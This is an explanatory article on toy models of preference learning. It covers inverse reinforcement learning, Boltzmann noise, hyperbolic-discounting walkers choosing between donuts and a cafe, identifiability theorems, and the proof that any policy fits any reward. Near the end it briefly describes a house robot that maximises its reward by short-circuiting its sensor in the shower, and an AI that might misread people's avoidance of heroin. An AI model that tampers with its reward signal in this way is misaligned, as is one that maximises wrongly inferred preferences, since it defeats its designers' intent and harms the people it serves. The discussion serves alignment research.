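# Toy models of preference learning that split inconsistent choices into a reward and a bias

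## What it means to split choices into a reward and a bias

Preference learning means inferring what a person or other agent wants from its choices. The usual method in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward from observed behaviour. A reward is a function that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Cognitive scientists call much the same thing inverse planning. Economists have their own version, dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust (2026) compare with the machine-learning one in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

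Inferring what people want from their choices is easiest when they choose what they want, but often they do not. Smokers who want to quit keep smoking, and people put off work they care about until the last day. An observer of such choices has to separate the reward, which is what the person wants, from the bias, which is the systematic way the person falls short of pursuing it. Neither can be seen directly. Toy models of preference learning are small artificial problems, such as a grid of streets with a few restaurants, in which researchers test whether an observer can separate the two.

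### From a reward to a policy

These models commonly use a Markov decision process, which consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state.

An invented example shows the parts at work. An office worker stands at a lunch counter (the state) and can take a donut or a salad (the actions). The donut gives a reward of 3 at once and leads to a sluggish afternoon worth 0. The salad gives 1 at once and leads to an alert afternoon worth 4. With γ = 0.9 the salad comes to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the donut to 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3, so the best policy takes the salad. The Bellman equation extends this sum to any number of steps:

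V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

The value V of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The quantity in the brackets, Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on.

Real people may not solve this equation correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore put a planner between the reward and the policy. The planner p is a function that takes in a reward R and gives out a policy π, including any mistakes the person makes, so p(R) = π. Any pair of planner and reward that produces the observed policy is a decomposition of it. Suppose the office worker takes the donut. At least two decompositions could produce this choice. In one, the rewards are as above and the planner is short-sighted,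 with a discount factor of 0.4, which lowers the salad's value to 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6. In the other, the planner is flawless and the worker values an alert afternoon at 1 instead of 4, so the salad is worth only 1.9.

Short-sightedness is one of many ways a planner can go wrong. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) generates several biases by altering individual terms of the Bellman equation. Changing the transition probabilities produces optimism or an illusion of control, distorting the reward produces loss aversion, and replacing the maximum with a less strict choice rule produces random error.

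### Why random error is a poor substitute for bias

Most work on reward inference allows for that last kind of mistake and no other. Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that better options are chosen more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over all available actions b

The constant β measures how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows its choices get closer to optimal. With two options the formula reduces to ln(P(a)/P(b)) = β × (Q(a) − Q(b)), so an observer can calculate the gap in value from how often the agent chooses each option. The assumption remains standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of their answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues,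 2026) points out that developers typically hold β fixed and so treat every departure from the reward as uniform noise.

We can attribute the randomness in this formula to either the reward or the planner. Economists derive the formula by assuming that a person always picks the best option, given passing tastes that the observer cannot see, so the randomness is part of the reward. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, as Rawat and Rust describe it, treats the randomness as error by the planner.

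The Boltzmann model also assumes that a person's errors are independent of one another, but errors that come from habit are correlated. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, and the observer knows how the person values each route, yet the person takes route A four days in a row. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B for day five, with the same probability as on day one, because it treats each day's error as independent.

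Boltzmann noise also cannot explain why someone would usually pick the option they value less. Between two options, the better one is chosen at least half the time, whatever the value of β. An algorithm that models only this noise can therefore fit such choices only by inferring a higher reward for the option the person picks. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

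In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans calculate what two models would infer about a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and does it on the last. A flawless agent would do the work on day one or never, since waiting gains nothing. The first model explains departures from this ideal only as random noise. After six days of idleness, it assigns a very high probability to Alice valuing the finished paper less than she dislikes the work. The second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a steep preference for the present that makes people reverse their plans as a temptation gets close. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When Alice finally does the work, the noise-only model attributes all her behavior to high randomness, and its estimates return roughly to where they started.

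Collecting more choices of the same kind would only make the wrong answer more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this argument to language models. It contrasts random labelling errors, which neural networks often tolerate in large numbers, with errors that consistently favour one direction, which are likely to end up in the learned reward.

### The donut and the salad

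In a second invented example, a person takes a donut over a salad 7 times in 10 when choosing for now, and 3 times in 10 when choosing for next week. With β set to 1, the choices for now imply a value gap of ln(7/3) = 0.85 in the donut's favour, and the choices for next week imply ln(3/7) = −0.85, so no single gap fits both. An observer who pooled the data to fit one gap would count ten donuts in twenty choices and conclude that the person is indifferent, which is wrong for both occasions.

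Adding a bias to the model gives three unknowns: the true gap g, the bias n in choosing for now, and the bias w in choosing for next week. The data give only two equations, g + n = 0.85 and g + w = −0.85.

| Assumption | True gap (donut minus salad) | Bias when choosing for now | Bias when choosing for next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice for next week is unbiased | −0.85 | +1.69 | 0 |
| The choice for now is unbiased | +0.85 | 0 | −1.69 |
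| Both are equally biased | 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 |

In the top row, the person wants the salad, and temptation adds 1.69 to the donut when it is within reach. In the middle row, the person wants the donut, and the same 1.69 is a bias in planning ahead, perhaps because they like to think of themselves as someone who eats salad. One could also say that there is no bias and that the person wants donuts today and salads next week. All three accounts reproduce the 7 in 10 and the 3 in 10 exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

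*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) documents this pattern in 200 employees of Amsterdam firms. Each chose a free snack for the following week, either fruit or something unhealthy like a chocolate bar or crisps, and could choose again when the week was up. People chose far more unhealthy snacks for immediate eating than they had in advance. The advance choices were distorted too, which counts against treating them as people's true preferences. People who chose in the late afternoon, when they were hungry, picked more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who chose just after lunch.

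The psychology doesn't settle which choice shows what the person really wants, either. Read and van Leeuwen start from the principle that the preferences that should count are the ones a person will have when the consequences arrive, which favours the choice made at the moment of eating. But they explain the switch to chocolate by saying that people give disproportionate weight to immediate pleasure, which favours the choice made in advance.

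### Three sources of ambiguity

A reward is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would single it out. Three things can prevent this, and some matter much more than others.

The mildest ambiguity is rescaling. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent behaves identically whether its reward is in dollars or in cents, and whether or not it receives a fixed bonus in every state. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the donut calculation, doubling β and halving every gap would not change the percentages. No amount of data can remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't affect any decision about what to do for the person.

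Observing people in too few environments also makes their rewards harder to identify. In the lunch counter example, the salad was worth 1 now plus an alert afternoon worth 4. A different worker might love salad, with a reward of 4.6 on the spot and nothing for the afternoon. For both workers the salad totals 4.6 and the donut 3, so they behave alike. If the office installs a coffee machine that makes everyone alert whatever they eat, the first worker switches to the donut, which now totals 6.6 against the salad's 4.6, while the salad lover still chooses salad. Observing people in new environments can therefore distinguish rewards that lead to the same choices in the old ones. Amin and Singh show that, if the observer can design the environments freely, a small number of them is enough to recover the reward up to rescaling. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and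 Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for agents who randomise in the Boltzmann manner, two different discount factors or two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

Both results depend on knowing the planner. Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, and Cao and colleagues assume a particular form of randomness. If the planner is unknown, there is a last source of ambiguity, unknown irrationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann add to Amin and Singh's list. It is the worst of the three because further observation does not necessarily reduce it. Asking the donut eater to choose for tomorrow, next month and next year could show exactly how the preference shifts with delay, but not which delay gives a choice free of bias. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, with a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any policy.

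Choosing between reward and bias pairs that fit the data equally well requires a normative assumption, which is a premise from outside the data about what counts as wanting something or making a mistake. Such premises can be fairly weak. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires only that someone declare an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. It then keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

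### What a toy model can measure

Researchers work with simulated people mainly because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Chan and colleagues point out that to check an algorithm against real people's rewards, experimenters would first have to infer those rewards from what the people did or said, using their own assumptions about bias. If those assumptions were wrong, the check would confirm the error. Experimenters also cannot give a volunteer one bias and no others. With a simulated agent, the researcher specifies the reward and the bias, generates the choices, hides the answer and sees what an algorithm recovers.

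A drawback of simulation is that the agent has only the faults its designers thought to include. Steinhardt and Evans point out that real records, unlike the simulation, often don't show what action a person took, what the person knew at the time, or which long-term goal a dull task served.

When the true reward is known, researchers can test separately whether an algorithm predicts choices, recovers the reward, and leads to good results when a machine acts on what it has learned. Prediction is the easiest of these to check and the least informative. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that wrongly assumes this person enjoys boring work is still right 99 per cent of the time.

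How well a policy acts is measured by regret, the reward lost by following it instead of the best policy. Suppose that the donut eater truly prefers salad by 0.85 and that a software assistant orders the lunches. An assistant that learned from the eater's choices for now, without allowing for temptation, predicts those choices perfectly but orders donuts, with a regret of 0.85 each time. Another assistant infers that salad is better by only 0.1. This estimate is far too low, but the assistant still orders salad and incurs no regret. The same error can cause regret in a different environment. If fetching the salad takes effort that lowers its reward by 0.5, the second assistant orders the donut and incurs a regret of 0.35.

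Researchers disagree about how closely the three measures track one another. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much a slightly wrong model of a person can distort the inferred reward. They construct cases in which a tiny difference between the assumed and actual behaviour produces an enormous error, but these cases are contrived because the bias is placed on exactly the actions the observer sees. They also prove that, under a smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The condition roughly requires that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. This result would make any improvement to the model of the person worthwhile.

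In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that Hong and colleagues leave the condition mostly unexamined and use a measure under which two very different rewards can count as close. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models of behaviour are robust to some kinds of error but highly sensitive to others. For example, a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

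## Inferring the preferences of a simulated walker who gives in to temptation

An observer can try to infer the discount rate together with the reward, as Evans and colleagues did, instead of assuming it. Their algorithm uses a simulated person's walking route to lunch to estimate which restaurants the person likes, how steeply they discount the future, which restaurants they think are open and how erratic their choices are.

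### Two routes to lunch

The walk takes place on a grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of one donut chain. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, contains the full map. The nearer donut store is 4 steps from the start. The direct route to the cafe leads the other way, takes 7 steps and passes the other donut store, which is 5 steps from the start. A 9-step route turns off early and passes the noodle shop instead of a donut store on the way to the cafe.

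One walker sets off along the direct route to the cafe but goes into the donut store on the way. A flawless planner who knew the area and liked both donut stores equally would never take this path, because it would have gone to the nearer store if it wanted a donut and kept walking if it wanted the cafe. Another walker reaches the cafe by the 9-step route, which wastes two steps.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain both paths. A reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where the constant k sets how impatient the walker is. Suppose k = 1 and the street is simpler, with a donut store four steps ahead that is worth 6 and a cafe two steps past it that is worth 10. At the start, the donut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the cafe for 10/7 = 1.43, so the walker heads for the cafe. At the store's door, the donut counts for its full 6 and the cafe for 10/3 = 3.33, so the walker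 goes in.

The reversal happens because the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so two extra steps lower a reward's value a lot when it is close and very little when it is far away. Under exponential discounting, each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ. The cafe's two extra steps would then reduce its value by the same proportion at every point on the walk, and the walker's preference would never reverse. Any smooth discount curve other than the exponential can produce reversals, a result the textbook traces to a 1955 paper by Strotz.

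The walker's behavior also depends on whether it predicts the reversal. Evans and colleagues take this distinction from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin. A naive walker assumes that its later self will weigh the restaurants as it does now, so it wrongly expects to walk past the donuts. A sophisticated walker predicts its later choices correctly and plans accordingly.

Two walkers with identical tastes can therefore take different routes. Suppose that k = 2, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 22, with no noise or walking cost. From the start, the nearer donut counts for 10/9 = 1.11, the cafe by the direct route for 22/15 = 1.47, and the cafe by the long route for 22/19 = 1.16. The naive walker takes the direct route. One step from the donut store on that route, the donut counts for 10/3 = 3.33 and the cafe, three steps away, for 22/7 = 3.14, so the naive walker eats a donut. The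 sophisticated walker foresees this, rules out the direct route, and takes the long route because 1.16 is slightly more than the nearer donut's 1.11.

If roadworks closed the long route, the sophisticated walker would go straight to the nearer donut store. An observer would see exactly what a person who liked donuts best would do, although this walker values the cafe more than twice as highly as donuts.

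### The walker as a program

Evans and colleagues write the walker in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic programs. These are programs that make random choices, and the language has built-in methods for reasoning backwards from an observed output to the hidden settings that probably produced it. The walker consists of two functions that call each other. One picks an action by the Boltzmann rule, with a reliability constant α (the β of the earlier formula). The other calculates what an action is worth:

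EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U(s, a) is the reward, which Evans and colleagues call utility, for taking action a in state s. The delay d is how many steps ahead the walker is imagining, s′ is the state it would reach next, and a′ is the action it expects to take there.

The program predicts a′ by running the walker's own choice rule within the walker's plan. The naive walker runs the rule with a delay of d + 1, so its imagined later self still judges everything from the starting point. The sophisticated walker runs it with a delay of 0. Since every real choice is also made at delay 0, the sophisticated walker predicts correctly. Changing this one argument turns one kind of walker into the other, and a programmer could add other biases in much the same way.

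Each restaurant gives two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later. In the textbook, these stand for how good the food tastes and how the person feels after eating it. A donut shop that gives most of its reward on arrival is especially tempting to a walker standing next to it.

### Working backwards from the route

The observer sees only the route. The unknowns are the rewards U, the walker's beliefs p about which restaurants are open, its type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount constant k and the reliability α. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination:

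P(U, p, Y, k, α | route) ∝ P(route | U, p, Y, k, α) × P(U, p, Y, k, α)

The last term is the prior, which describes what the observer believes before seeing the route. Evans and colleagues use a uniform prior, with every value between fixed limits equally likely, and treat the unknowns as independent. The term before the prior comes from running the walker program with those settings and multiplying the probabilities of the observed steps. The computer divides each continuous quantity into a limited number of values and goes through every combination, storing intermediate results to avoid recalculating them.

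A smaller program in the textbook models a procrastinator much like Alice with her tedious paper. It allows eight possible rewards for finishing, five levels of noise and five discount constants, which makes 200 possible people. For each one, it calculates the probability of the observed delay, multiplies that by the prior and divides by the total for all 200. With two days left, the program gives a probability of about 0.2 that the person will do the work at the last minute. A version without discounting gives 0.005. The higher figure is still modest because the 200 include people who do not discount at all and people so impatient that they would not work even on the last day.

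### Why the cafe's value depends on the discount rate

For the walker, the calculation produces a relation between the cafe's value and k instead of a single value for each. One can work out this relation by hand for a noiseless walker with no walking costs and no later rewards. If a naive walker ends up at the donut store on the way, the cafe must have looked better from the start than the nearer donut, so

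cafe / (1 + 7k) > donut / (1 + 4k)

and at the door the donut must have looked better than the cafe, so

cafe / (1 + 3k) < donut / (1 + k)

The long route also requires that the walker would have given in at the door, and that it prefers the cafe by the long route to a donut both at the start and at the corner where it turns off. The table gives the values of the cafe, measured in donuts, that meet these conditions.

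| Discount constant k | Naive walker stops at the donut store on the way | Sophisticated walker takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 to 1.67 | impossible |
| 1 | 1.60 to 2.00 | impossible |
| 2 | 1.67 to 2.33 | 2.14 to 2.33 |
| 4 | 1.71 to 2.60 | 2.23 to 2.60 |

Every figure in the table is above 1, so under either explanation the walker values the cafe more than a donut. How much more depends on k, because a more impatient walker can give in to the donut even when the cafe is very good. A sophisticated walker who valued the cafe below the range would go to the nearer donut store, and one who valued it above the range would walk straight past the donuts without giving in. The results Evans and colleagues plot for the long route follow this pattern. When the cafe's value is low, no discount rate explains the route well, and the best explanations pair a higher value with a higher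 discount rate.

Temptation is only one possible explanation. A very erratic walker could take either route by chance. The walker who stops for a donut may not know that the nearer store is open, or may like the other branch better. If the noodle shop is closed, the walker on the long route may have set out for noodles, found the door locked and gone on to the cafe. The algorithm keeps all of these possibilities and links them to one another. For example, the long route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the walker firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, but it provides no information about how much the walker likes noodles if the walker knew that the shop was closed.

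### Two donuts against one salad

Evans and colleagues then gave the algorithm three walks by the same person. The walker ate at the donut chain twice and once took the long route to the cafe. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that the walker prefers the cafe, though counting choices would suggest a preference for donuts.

The single trip to the cafe can outweigh the two donut visits because it is harder to explain. A person who prefers the cafe but discounts steeply will often eat donuts, so the donut visits fit either preference fairly well. But someone who prefers donuts has little reason to take a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe. When the researchers made high noise less likely in the prior, the probability rose above 0.59, because chance became a less plausible explanation for the detour. A version of the algorithm without discounting inferred a preference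 for donuts and had to attribute the detour to noise, which made its predictions of later choices vague.

Still, a probability of 0.59 supports only a weak conclusion about which restaurant the walker prefers. If the priors for the two restaurants cover the same range, the observer starts at 0.5, and the three walks move the odds from even to about 1.4 to 1. The result does show that allowing for a bias can reverse the inferred preference.

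### Comparing the algorithm with human onlookers

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm with human judges, on the assumption that people are good at working out one another's preferences in simple, everyday situations. They report no test of whether the algorithm could find a hidden reward that they had set themselves.

In one experiment, 120 people were split into two groups. One group saw the walk that ends in a donut, and the other saw the long route to the cafe. Both groups knew that the walker was well informed about the restaurants, and had already seen two walks that suggested a liking for the cafe. They then rated, from 1 to 3, four of the explanations that people had written most often in a pilot study. The group that saw the donut walk gave the highest rating to giving in to temptation, and the group that saw the long route gave it to avoiding temptation. Wanting variety,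 liking donuts best and enjoying a long walk all scored lower.

People were less inclined to think of temptation when they knew less about the walker. In the next experiment, they were not shown the earlier walks or told that the walker was well informed, and they wrote explanations in their own words. Thirty-one participants explained the donut walk and 40 explained the long route. More of them mentioned mistaken beliefs or ordinary tastes than temptation. One thought that the walker had not known about the closer donut store, and another thought that the noodle shop had turned out to be closed.

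The researchers sorted these explanations into categories and used their model to calculate how probable each one made the observed route. The model's top three explanations matched the participants' for both walks. Temptation scores low in the model because it requires the rewards to fall within a narrow range. For example, if the cafe could be worth anything from one to three donuts, a noiseless sophisticated walker with k = 2 would take the long route in less than a tenth of that range.

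In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged which restaurant the walker preferred. The cafe got 54 per cent, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 59 per cent. This is the weakest of the three results, since 54 per cent of 50 people is 27 against 23. The researchers give a 95 per cent margin of 7 points, which already includes an even split. If each person gave one answer, though, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95 per cent margin should be about 14 points. If all 50 people had chosen at random, the cafe would have received at least 27 votes about one time in three.

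The experiment counts against the idea that people assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. If everyone followed that rule, nearly all 50 participants would have said donuts, but only 23 did.

### What the researchers supplied

The algorithm could infer temptation because its designers had included temptation in its model of walkers. It considers only walkers who do not discount, naive walkers and sophisticated walkers. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture notes on a simplified version of hyperbolic discounting that economists often use, also covers partial naivety, in which a person expects to be tempted but underestimates how much. If a real walker were like this, the algorithm would have to choose the nearest available type or account for the difference with noise and altered rewards.

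People also take poor routes because they are new to a place. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. They consider learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero and learners who gradually settle into Boltzmann-rational behaviour. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and prove that no guarantee is possible in other cases. Evans and colleagues allow for false beliefs, but their walkers do not get better at planning with practice.

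Even when the model includes the right bias, the behaviour may reveal little about the reward. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper and then does nothing for the seven days that remain. An algorithm that allows for discounting gives a higher estimate of how much this person values helping the friend than one that does not, but both estimates are low because someone who never does the work behaves much like someone who does not care.

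Using onlookers as the standard creates a different problem. People may attribute a detour to temptation because that is a familiar explanation, even if it is wrong for the person they are watching. Agreement with them shows that the algorithm reasons about temptation roughly as ordinary people do. The original plan was closer to a direct test. According to *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a Future of Life Institute page about the research it funded, the project was going to use real-world data and compare the algorithms' inferences with people's own judgements of their preferences. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human inference and more realistic settings as their two priorities for further work.

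The analysis also defines preferences, by choice, in terms of the undiscounted rewards, which makes the discount curve part of the planner and eating the donut a lapse. Someone who thinks that what matters is what a person wants at the moment of eating could accept every number in the analysis and still conclude that the walker got what it wanted.

### When the observer knows the discount rate exactly

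Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that an observer who knows the walker's type and discount constant, and has unlimited data, may still be unable to work out what the walker would do without the bias. They point out that earlier work on hyperbolic discounters, including that of Evans and colleagues, had not formally established to what extent the reward can be inferred from behaviour.

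Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. A naive person buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated person does not buy it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three follow the same plan.

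Skalse and Abate then add Boltzmann noise, which makes the probability of each choice depend only on the differences in value between actions. Raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount therefore leaves behaviour unchanged. For naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that this is the only ambiguity that remains with unlimited data.

This matters to an observer who wants to correct for the bias, though not to one who only wants to predict what the same person will do in the same place. Imagine two office workers at a lunch counter, both with k = 1 and both getting an immediate reward of 6 from a donut. The first neither enjoys nor dislikes eating salad but feels good one step later, a reward of 10 that the delay discounts to 5. The second enjoys the taste of salad, an immediate reward of 5, and feels no different afterwards. Both weigh 6 against 5 and choose the donut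 equally often. A helper who counts delayed rewards in full should bring the first worker salad (10 against 6) and the second a donut (6 against 5). But even knowing k, the helper could not tell which worker is which from their choices at this counter, however many lunches it observed.

According to Skalse and Abate, the problem is nearly universal. They consider environments in which every episode ends after a limited number of steps and the agent has some influence over where it goes. In any such environment, every reward has a counterpart that leads to the same biased behaviour but a different best policy under exponential discounting. The theorem's only exception is when the two discount functions give the next step the same weight relative to the present. Even then, the ambiguity still arises in some environment unless the functions also match at longer delays.

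These theorems allow any action in any state to carry a reward, whereas in Evans and colleagues' grid the rewards come mainly from the restaurants. This restriction helps the observer. A meal's immediate and later rewards count in different proportions from different distances, so choices made at several points along the street could help to separate the two rewards. But in a real neighbourhood, a person might take the long route because it runs through a park, and an observer who had ruled out rewards for walking would conclude that the person was avoiding the temptation of donuts.

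## Proof that any choices fit any reward

An observer who knows a person's discount rate exactly can still fail to recover the reward from choices at one lunch counter. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer with far more information. This observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open, even for someone making simple decisions in a toy universe.

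Armstrong and Mindermann also start with an observer that knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so it can already predict every action and would learn nothing by watching longer. They prove that such an observer cannot work out the reward without further assumptions, and they argue that a preference for simple explanations would not help.

### The proof

*Theorem.* For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

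*Proof.* Let p be the planner that gives out π whatever reward it takes in. Then p(R) = π.

This planner describes someone who would act the same way whatever they wanted, which is odd, but it predicts every action correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any fixed planner that can produce the observed policy, some reward makes it do so. An observer who insists that people are perfectly rational can therefore always find a reward that makes their choices rational.

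The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To judge how well a reward R explains a policy, an observer has to add up over all planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last term is the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour. The sum cannot be calculated without it, and it cannot be inferred from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that what ought to be does not follow from any facts about what is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the argument to the training of language models, where records of which answers people preferred are also only facts about what they chose.

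### Five explanations of two meals

Two states and two actions are enough to show what the theorem permits. Suppose a person's policy is to always eat a donut at lunch and a salad at dinner. The states are lunch and dinner, and the actions are eating a donut and eating a salad.

Most people would probably say that this person prefers salad and gives in to temptation at lunch. Suppose the reward is 1 for a salad and 0 for a donut at either meal, and the planner adds 2 to the donut at lunch before picking the higher total. It then picks the donut at lunch, 2 to 1, and the salad at dinner, 1 to 0.

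Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other decompositions, which they call degenerate, that work for any policy whatever:

- The indifferent planner is the one from the proof. It produces donut then salad regardless of the reward, so the reward can be zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. It goes with a reward of 1 for doing what the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
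- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. It goes with the negative of the greedy planner's reward, so the person gets −1 for each thing they do.

Negating both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation gives another explanation of the same choices. For any planner p, the negated planner −p reverses the sign of the reward it receives and then does what p would do, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Giving it the reversed reward produces the original policy, since (−p)(−R) = p(R). This works for every decomposition.

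| Planner | Donut at lunch | Salad at lunch | Donut at dinner | Salad at dinner | Best menu under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted at lunch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Salad, salad |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Donut, salad |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Salad, donut |
| Tempted planner, negated | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Donut, donut |

All five rows reproduce the two meals exactly, but each of the four possible menus is the best way to help under at least one row. The rows also imply different things about how well the person is doing. With the greedy or the indifferent planner, the person never makes a mistake, while with the anti-greedy planner, every meal is a mistake.

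The greedy pair has a version for people who choose at random with fixed probabilities. If someone takes the donut 7 times in 10, a reward of ln 0.7 = −0.36 for the donut and ln 0.3 = −1.20 for the salad fits their choices, because the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 turns these rewards back into probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the policy is always a reward that fits such an agent. So even an observer who has settled on a planner can infer a reward that only restates what the person did.

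### How badly a helper can do

Not knowing a person's reward would matter less if a helper could find a policy that did fairly well under every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If any fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the reading is false or the shower really is the best place to be. A biased planner distorts the evidence about a person's reward in much the same way.

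Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of following policy π when the true reward is R. The theorem states that for any policy π

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy has under any reward

The proof pairs each reward R, which runs from 0 to 1 per step, with its opposite, 1 − R. A helper that earns a total of G over t steps under R earns t − G under the opposite. If M and m are the best and worst totals possible under R, then the best total under the opposite is t − m. The helper's regret is M − G under R and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the opposite. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the theorem.

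In the two-meal example, suppose that either salads are worth 1 and donuts 0, or the other way round. Serving two salads has a regret of 0 in one case and 2 in the other. Serving one of each has a regret of 1 in both cases, and no menu has a lower worst-case regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example with two states, only one of which is worth anything. If the agent does not know which state that is, it can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

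The figure of half applies to a helper that hedges. A helper that instead picks one reward and maximises it does as badly as possible if the opposite reward is the true one, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann describe the potential regret as near-maximal. The theorem concerns only the worst case, so the helper could reasonably ignore the opposite reward if the observer had grounds for thinking it very unlikely.

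### Why simplicity does not single out the right pair

Researchers usually get around results like this one by assuming that simpler explanations are more probable. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong illustrates this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory, but general relativity is simpler.

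In physics, choosing the wrong one of these two theories would do no harm, because they make the same predictions. Armstrong argues that choosing the wrong preferences could do harm even if they predict the same behaviour, because an AI that maximised one set could produce a very different world from an AI that maximised another. A commenter gives the example of a daily coffee drinker, who may want the coffee or may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. An AI could likewise treat people's avoidance of heroin as the mistake, because after trying it they would behave as if they wanted more.

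Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million nines have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a program that prints a million random digits can hardly be shorter than a list of those digits. The usual way to turn complexity into probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each additional bit of program length.

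The argument that degenerate pairs are simple has two steps. The first sets a minimum length for any decomposition. Suppose that the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and that the instruction to run a planner on a reward takes 100 bits. Running a decomposition's planner on its reward produces the policy, so a decomposition shorter than 999,900 bits would give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits, which contradicts the assumption.

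The second step builds a degenerate pair from the policy by adding some code. For the indifferent planner, the extra code is an instruction to ignore the reward and run the policy, and for the greedy planner, it is a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches the policy's output. If the extra code also takes 100 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long. Each pair is then within 200 bits of the simplest possible decomposition, however complicated the person is.

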